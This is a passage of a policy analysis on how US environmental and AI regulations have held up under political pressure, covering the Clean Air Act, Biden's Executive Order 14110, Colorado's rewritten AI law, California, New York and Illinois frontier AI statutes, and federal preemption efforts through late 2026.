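The Clean Air Act of 1970 has lasted much longer. The Senate passed it unanimously, and only one House member voted against it. Congress revised it heavily in 1977 and 1990 but kept its central duties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national limits on common pollutants at levels that protect public health and review those limits every five years.

Early political pressure weakened the US Clean Air Act. The act originally required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% by the mid-1970s. After several postponements, Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. Meanwhile, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars, so abolishing the limits would then have saved them less. The 1990 amendments strengthened the act by adding a programme against acid rain.

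The act also allows citizen suits, in which anyone can sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit, usually after giving 60 days' notice, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the act requires. In the early 1990s the EPA was years late in reviewing its limits on soot and other fine particles. The American Lung Association sued, a court set a deadline, and in 1997 the agency issued its first limits on the smallest particles. The Supreme Court largely upheld the agency's approach in 2001. The act made the duty to review the limits permanent but let the limits themselves change, and people outside government could force the adjustment when officials neglected it.

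Suits against polluters can take many years. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over thousands of violations at its complex in Baytown, Texas. They pursued the case through changes of administration, and in December 2024 an appeals court left a $14.25 million penalty in place.

It is hard to say how much citizen suits contributed to the act's long life, because the act also began with support from both parties, addressed pollution that people could see and smell, and gave states a large part in carrying it out. A comparison with similar laws that lacked citizen suits would be better evidence, but Congress included them in most major environmental laws of the 1970s, which leaves few laws to compare.

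The act is now under heavy pressure, although its main provisions remain law. In the spring of 2025 Congress voted under the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's permission to set stricter standards for cars and trucks, and President Trump signed the measures that June. The Senate passed them by simple majority, although its parliamentarian had advised that such permissions were not rules covered by that procedure. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. States and environmental groups are challenging that decision in court. In the meantime, citizen suits against polluters can enforce only the limits that still exist.

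### What transfers to AI

The statistical studies cover American federal laws and programmes, most of them nothing like AI regulation, so their yearly rates should not be used to forecast what will happen to a state AI law or an EU regulation. The cases are more useful for showing where a rule is vulnerable, though these few well-known laws are not a representative sample.

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. Sulphur dioxide has not changed since 1970, so a review every five years is usually enough. The AI systems that worry legislators may be quite different after two years, so a law could become useless well before the age at which Ragusa found repeal most likely. Developers may also have less invested in compliance. A carmaker that has redesigned its engines cannot easily go back, but an AI company can move its safety testers to other work within weeks.

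The small number of frontier developers could make rules on them easier to weaken or easier to defend. They can coordinate a lobbying campaign more easily than the thousands of factories and power plants covered by the Clean Air Act. The banks that gained most from the higher threshold in 2018 numbered only about two dozen. But a regulator can watch five companies more closely than five thousand, and a single successful lawsuit could cover a large part of the industry. If one developer wanted to keep a rule, the others would find it harder to claim that it was unworkable.

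The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to give dozens of coal-fired power plants two more years to meet tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, arguing that the country needed their electricity. A national security argument would be easier to make for a frontier AI model that the armed forces already used. If an AI statute contained a similar exemption, a president could exempt individual developers from its requirements without Congress amending it.

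## How US executive orders and state AI laws fared after adoption

Since 2023, federal AI rules based on presidential authority and state AI laws have faced many of the same pressures. AI and chip companies wanted lighter rules, and the president who took office in January 2025 largely agreed with them. If legal form protects a rule, the state statutes should have kept more of their content than the federal rules did, and most have. But Colorado's statute, the broadest, never took effect, while a federal executive order bound developers for almost fifteen months.

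### Federal rules that the executive could undo alone

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry, so he needed no vote in Congress. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

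The theory of veto points predicts this outcome for an executive order. However, the order's figure of 10^26 operations outlasted it. California and New York both used that figure to define frontier models in their own statutes, which a president cannot revoke.

Commerce's rule on chip exports was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, and to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Commerce announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Agencies usually need longer to undo a regulation, but Congress has exempted export controls from the normal duty to take public comments first, so this rule was about as easy to cancel as an executive order.

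Older limits on selling advanced chips to China stayed in force, but officials can weaken them considerably by granting licences, without repealing, amending or violating the rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

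Executive rules can also become stricter quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties in Congress were also trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, taking the decision away from the president.

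The 2024 memorandum on government agencies' own use of AI lost less than the other two. Its 2025 replacement dropped notice and opt-out but kept appeals, human oversight and the lists of AI systems. A 2020 statute helps explain this, because it required the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and update it regularly. The new administration could therefore rewrite the guidance but could not simply abolish it. Congress had not required the two protections that the replacement dropped.

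In September 2026 the White House tried a different approach to frontier developers, a voluntary accord signed by six companies. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the accord calls for internal safety controls, dedicated safety teams, independent outside evaluation and oversight by company boards. It goes further than Order 14110, which let developers do their own testing. But because it is voluntary, it isn't an external legal constraint, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

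### How Colorado's law was lost before it began

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The Colorado business news site *The Sum & Substance* reported in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) that the bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto his state's version, and Rodriguez went ahead alone.

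The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, complaining that legislators had rushed it through. Polis, a Democrat like Rodriguez, signed it on 17 May 2024 but wrote that he did so "with reservations". He urged everyone involved to improve the law before its effective date of 1 February 2026. The state attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few safeguards.

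In May 2025 Rodriguez proposed a much narrower version of the law, but Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that it did not go far enough for many technology companies, and the bill died at the end of the session. A last-minute attempt, backed by Polis, to delay the law until January 2027 also failed. That August, legislators considered two replacements in a special session. One would have made developers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) jointly liable, so that an injured person could collect a whole award from either. Both bills failed because of the dispute over liability, and the legislature agreed only to move the start date to 30 June 2026.

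*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) blamed intensive lobbying for the delay and warned that the delay gave companies another legislative session to get the law weakened or repealed. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research organisation that supported stronger rules, but her warning proved accurate.

In October 2025 Polis convened a private working group of business, education, labour and civil rights representatives. He announced on 17 March 2026 that it had unanimously agreed on a new framework. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) described the plan as dropping audit requirements and focusing on notices. Some of the group's members thought the framework still needed work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 1 May legislators introduced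 a bill based largely on the framework. They passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued over the 2024 law on 9 April, arguing that it was too vague and violated freedom of speech, among other constitutional claims. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law denied people equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Three days later, with the state's agreement, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement passed that session until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), shows no decision on the constitutional claims as of mid-November.

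The table compares the official summary of the old law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the signed text of the new one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Developers and deployers take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Gone |
| Deployers run a risk management programme | Gone |
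| Deployers assess each system's impact and review it every year for discrimination | Gone |
| Companies report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Gone |
| Companies publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they manage the risks | Gone |
| Companies tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | Gone as a general duty, though Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in 2026 |
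| Developers give deployers information about a system | Kept, without the material for impact assessments |
| Deployers notify people that AI is involved in an important decision | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| People can correct inaccurate personal data | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| People can appeal to a human where "technically feasible" | Kept where "commercially reasonable" |

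The 2024 law also rewarded compliance through two legal protections that the new law omits. The first was a presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's specific duties, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The second was a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk management framework and found and fixed their own violations.

Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told KUNC that the new one was "more of a notice bill" (*Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology*, 2026). The main change for developers is that Colorado no longer requires them to look for discrimination in their own products. They must describe a system's intended uses, known risks and training data to their customers. If the system helps a customer turn someone down, the customer must explain the system's role to that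 person within 30 days.

The new law is stronger in a few places. It voids contract terms that would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own discriminatory use of AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It also confirms that people can bring claims against developers and deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. Neither version created a new private right of action.

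Businesses are still pressing for changes through the regulations that will implement the law. The state's Department of Law received more than sixty written comments on its August proposal and issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026 that was meant to be more workable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final regulations and the first duties or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. In late November the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after its predecessor's original effective date. The attorney general will probably be unable to enforce it at first because of the court's order.

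### California, New York and Illinois

State bills on frontier developers have mostly lost their heavier requirements before becoming law. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

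Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and duty of care. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That September, the state added voluntary outside verifiers through SB 813.

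New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill would have barred large developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed that ban, brought most of the text close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days, and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

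In both California and Colorado, the governor's power to veto bills worked against strict rules. The veto points that would now make California's SB 53 hard to repeal also kept audits out of it. In Colorado, Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 and it was weakened afterwards, in public, so Colorado's law looks much less durable than California's. If Polis had vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed the notice-based law two years later, Coloradans would have ended up with the same protections, and there would have been no repeal to count.

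Illinois went further than California and New York. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires certain large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), it also requires annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. California's governor had rejected an audit requirement two years earlier. No developer has to comply with the Illinois audit requirement until 2028, and legislators can still change it before then.

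In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told the state's legislators in early 2026 that it opposed the bill, and supporters withdrew it, though they plan to reintroduce it. Political pressure was enough to halt the bill without a federal law overriding it, perhaps because Utah's Republicans had less to lose by waiting than by openly defying a president of their own party.

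### The record side by side

| Instrument | Original duty | Pressure | How it changed | What remains in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers report very large training runs and safety tests | New president | The president revoked it after almost 15 months | No federal duty, though states use its computing threshold |
| Chip export rule (January 2025) | Exporters need licences for chips and some model weights | New president and chip companies | Commerce withdrew it before companies had to comply | Older limits on sales to China, with exceptions by licence |
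| Memorandum on agencies' AI (2024) | Agencies list systems, notify people and offer opt-outs and appeals | New president | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 | Lists, appeals and human oversight |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Companies prevent discrimination, assess systems and notify people | Business groups, the governor and a lawsuit | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it | Notice, correction and human review, from January 2027 |
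| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers hire auditors and take care to prevent catastrophe | AI companies and the governor | The governor vetoed it | The lighter SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Developers withhold models that pose unreasonable risks | AI companies and the governor | The governor obtained amendments | Safety frameworks and incident reports, from January 2027 |
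| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers publish frameworks and hire auditors | Too recent to judge | No change yet | All duties, with audits from 2028 |
| Utah bill (2026) | Developers publish safety and child protection plans | White House | Supporters withdrew it | Nothing, though supporters plan to return |

Order 14110 and SB 53 are the closest comparison because both required frontier developers to disclose safety information. The order depended on one president and ended when his successor took office. SB 53 took effect under that successor, who opposes strict state AI laws but has not been able to revoke it. Legal form mattered, but California's Democratic governor and legislature are also more sympathetic to such rules, so an order from the governor might have survived too.

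Colorado is harder to reconcile with the view that legal form protects a rule. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, so the party that passed the law was never voted out of power. The senator who wrote the law also sponsored its replacement. Veto points did slow the process, and two attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025 because the two sides could not agree. But the gridlock protected a law that had not yet taken effect, and each failure increased the pressure to delay it again.

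### What brought down Colorado's law?

One explanation for the Colorado law's troubles is that its duties were too heavy. Across these states, a law's fate depended more on how much it required of companies than on how many it covered. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied to only a handful of developers, but governors still rejected or reduced their strictest duties. SB 53 covered a similar group, required less and survived. Pluribus News reports that bills resembling Colorado's failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico, and that a Texas legislator overhauled his after business groups objected. These states had governors of both parties, so Polis alone cannot explain why such laws fared badly.

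The number of affected firms probably still mattered. Colorado's law covered employers, landlords, lenders and schools as well as AI developers, so legislators heard from local businesses, which were harder to dismiss than outsiders. Some companies and educational institutions feared that appeals would take up most of their staff's time. Existing trade associations such as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce could speak for the affected group, even though Olson's theory suggests that one so large should be hard to organise.

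Legislators compromised mostly by reducing what each company had to do, rather than by exempting more companies. They exempted many health care organisations, but they also removed an exemption for small businesses that deploy AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), finds that the new law still applies broadly to AI in important decisions but requires less of companies.

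Governor Polis's opposition partly explains the change. He signed the law unwillingly, tried to delay it, supported a federal moratorium on laws like it, and created the working group whose framework ended the deadlock. His office told the Reason Foundation, in *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, that state-by-state rules would leave consumers worse off. But he had held these views for two years without getting a rewrite through the legislature. That changed in 2026, when labour and consumer groups accepted a weaker law. They may have feared losing more if the stalemate continued, and they could see that the existing law might never take effect.

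The lawsuits are the weakest explanation for the content of the new law. Polis announced the framework, which already replaced most of the old duties with notices, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The final law is also stricter than the framework in some ways, when it should be weaker if the lawsuit had frightened legislators into further concessions. The framework, as *The Sum & Substance* described it in *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), gave companies 90 days to correct a violation without a penalty and did not restrict their contracts with each other. The law gives them 60 days, ends this correction period in 2030, and voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination. Rodriguez told KUNC that he had insisted on the expiry date.

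Federal pressure may still have influenced the working group before anyone sued. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order criticised Colorado's by name. The lawsuit separately affected enforcement, because the judge's order also covers the replacement law. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final regulations to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

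The long wait between signing and taking effect is also partly to blame. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, while Colorado's law was originally due to start more than twenty months after Polis signed it. The delay to June 2026 gave legislators three attempts at a rewrite. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 78%. In those two years, no one in Colorado received a notice or won an appeal under the law, so it gained none of the supporters that policy feedback can create. Some companies had built compliance programmes for it, as Jones Walker notes, but they had no revenue or customers that depended on it.

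Colorado's replacement law may be less likely to be repealed than the original. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that it had broad support from both parties, which Ragusa and Birkhead's work associates with a lower risk of repeal. Complying with it also costs less, so companies have less to gain by attacking it. Illinois's audit requirements are more vulnerable to political pressure. They affect few companies, as SB 1047 would have, but they are among the heaviest duties any state has put on frontier developers, who have until 2028 to get them delayed or removed.

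## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement, and every state law like it, with a single statute. Members of Congress have tried several times since May 2025 to pass one, and the White House has looked for ways to get much the same result without Congress. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had overridden a state AI law.

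### Two failures in Congress

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states by statute from regulating a subject at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do this for AI in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years, except for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Hung (2026) objects in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the ban would have applied whether or not a state law conflicted with a federal one, and that it would not have replaced the state rules with federal oversight.

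Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill to avoid the filibuster. To qualify the ban as a budget measure, the Senate's version made it a condition of federal broadband money. Some senators then proposed shortening it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium, but 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to Gundani (2025) in *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, supported it at first but changed her mind, warning that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass federal protections before blocking state ones.

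Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to strike it. Still, the filibuster did not cause the defeat, because Republicans held 53 seats and could have kept the ban without any Democratic votes.

In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. His allies tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and few members want to delay. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), that attempt failed too. Ending Senate debate on a defence bill normally takes 60 votes, so this time supporters also needed Democrats.

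### What an executive order can do to state law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. Agency regulations can displace state law only if Congress has authorized the agency to issue them. If the order had told California to stop enforcing SB 53, California could have ignored it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the signing.

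The order instead directs federal officials to put pressure on the states. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband programme once they have paid for their new networks.

To win a lawsuit against a state, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. If the judge agrees, the Constitution or that statute overrides the state law, and the executive order adds nothing to the legal argument. But a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even without a ruling, because legislators may decide that amending the law is cheaper than defending it. Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI law while xAI's lawsuit was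 pending, although the plan to rewrite that law came before the lawsuit.

The funding threat works in a similar way. Suppose a state expects $200 million of the leftover broadband money and sees a 25% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $50 million, which may deter legislators from passing a new AI bill even if they think a court would probably side with them. A state could sue, arguing that Congress created the programme to extend internet access and never authorised a condition about AI. Colorado's attorney general threatened such a challenge.

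The White House can sometimes stop a state AI bill with a letter. In February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that the state's frontier AI bill, HB 286, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. Sponsoring it doesn't seem to have hurt Doug Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One local race is weak evidence, but other Republican legislators have probably noticed it.

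By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on whether the order's funding condition is lawful or whether existing federal law displaces a state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as "stalled in the courts", but the obstacles it listed were threatened lawsuits and formal objections. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had objected to a separate attempt to preempt state AI laws through the Federal Communications Commission.

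### A framework and a theory of deception

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the statute it wanted from Congress. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not punish developers when someone else uses their products to break the law, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children, and could still decide where data centres go and how their own agencies buy AI. The framework has no legal force, but it showed that the administration had given up on a ban as broad as the 2025 moratorium.

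The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then tried to base preemption of state AI laws on the FTC Act, a statute more than a century old. Section 5 of the act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Order 14365 had told the commission to explain within 90 days when this ban displaces state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The commission voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late.

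Suppose a developer sells banks a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, and advertises it as the most accurate available. A state law requires the developer to adjust the model so that its scores differ less between racial groups. Under the FTC's theory, if the developer makes the adjustment without telling the banks, it has deceived them, because they are paying for accuracy and getting something else. The developer then cannot obey both the state and federal governments. The FTC (2026) says such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

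An obvious weakness of the theory is that the developer could tell the banks about the adjustment, which would end the deception and with it the conflict between the two laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a civil liberties group, argues that the commission would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring such disclaimers would make matters worse. EPIC (2026) and EFF both deny that the commission has the power to preempt these state laws.

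A policy statement also does not bind courts. It gives an agency's reading of the law, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to such readings. The commission's theory would also be hard to use against its target, the Colorado law that the order singled out. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that Colorado had already revised that law, and the new version no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination. The theory would be harder still to use against California's SB 53, which does not require developers to change their models' answers. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

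### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a concession to defenders of state regulation, the draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models but could still regulate how people use them. The federal audits and the freeze on state laws would end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

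Readers of the draft disagreed about which state laws it would displace. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave in place the new frontier laws in states such as Illinois, but DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could displace those of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them.

Two technology trade associations supported the draft, but unions, consumer groups and many state legislators opposed it. On 16 June, state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered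 the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its overly broad preemption.

The sponsors then divided the draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight House committees. They put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

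The word "new" is ambiguous. It could cover only duties that states create after the act passes, which would spare SB 53. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, so the sponsors apparently meant it to cover existing laws too.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act also has no expiry date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft, so states would be shut out until Congress changed the law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia was still attacking a three-year freeze at a panel on 1 December ("Three years is a lifetime in AI").

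The bill would bar states from requiring audits even of developers it exempts from federal ones. Its yearly audit applies only to frontier developers that earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years, but its ban on state audits has no such minimum. A company that trained a frontier model for $600 million would face no federal audit, and no state could require one. A Commerce Department official could raise the spending threshold by regulation but not lower it. A friendly administration could therefore exempt more developers without asking Congress, and states still could not require audits of them.

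The bill still lets state attorneys general who sign up sue developers for breaking the federal rules, which would help if the Justice Department stopped enforcing them. Under the rules for the largest developers, however, a state's case stops while the US attorney general pursues one over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a company could perhaps hold up state cases by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

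On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require more incident reports and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues say Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Two state audit laws under each version

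Suppose one state requires a large frontier developer to have an outside audit every three months, and another requires one every two years. The table shows how many audits the developer would need in each state, assuming that one audit can satisfy both state and federal law and that Trahan's rewrite keeps the bill's yearly audit requirement.

| Federal law | Strict state | Lenient state |
|---|---|---|
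| None | Four a year | One every two years |
| 2025 moratorium | None for ten years | None for ten years |
| June 2026 draft | Two a year for three years, then four | Two a year for three years, then one every two years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, if it reaches existing laws | One a year | One a year |
| Trahan's rewrite | Four a year | One a year |

The lenient state gains from every version except the moratorium, as would a state with no audit law. The strict state loses audits under every version except the rewrite. This helps explain why people who want more regulation can disagree about the same bill. Someone in a state unlikely to regulate AI could reasonably accept the July version, while someone in Illinois might not.

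With a floor, someone also has to decide which law is stricter. The lenient state's auditors might run their own tests on the model every two years, while federal auditors only check each year that the developer has followed its own framework. The developer could argue that the state law is weaker because its audits are less frequent, and a court would have to weigh the state's testing against the more frequent federal checks.

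A federal floor may give companies little of the uniformity they want. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that he cared about preemption only as a way to get a consistent national approach. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and companies would get nearly uniform rules, though stricter ones than most have asked for.

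### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of AI donors tried to influence who would vote on these bills. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by the group's political committee, Public First Action.

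| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates supported for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

These figures come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, which also found that many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Win rates are a poor measure of influence in such races. Suppose 40 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 50% chance. About 42 would be expected to win even if the group spent nothing, and 41 actually won. If all 17 of Public First's candidates were in even races, eight or nine would be expected to win, and ten did. These probabilities are invented, and differences this small could easily be chance, but Public First might have had more effect despite its much lower win rate.

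A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can still buy access, which is useful to a group that mostly wants to stop or soften bills, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

The network's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The network spent about $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million to help him, and nobody can say how he would have done if neither had spent anything. The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. After objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor said that he would not give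 again.

Two other state legislators who worked on AI laws did win seats in the House, both with Public First's support. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's 2024 law. They will be able to vote on whether Congress overrides laws like their own.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The second question asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly of electricity bills or a building site near their home. Neither result shows what voters think of preemption, since someone who fears AI might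 well prefer one strong national law to fifty state ones.

### Why the states have kept their authority

Gridlock partly explains why these attempts have not succeeded. It cannot explain the failure of the first and most dangerous one, which needed only a simple majority, but it fits the later ones better. The defence bill needed votes from both parties, and none of the 11 bills from the June draft had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) had argued that preemption would take a bipartisan deal even with the White House and the courts involved.

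The new Congress makes such a deal harder to avoid. To override state laws, Republicans would need the votes of 16 Democratic senators and more than 40 House Democrats. Democrats who want a federal floor need four Republican senators' votes to end debate, and they need the president's signature. Without the signature, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, far more than they have. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

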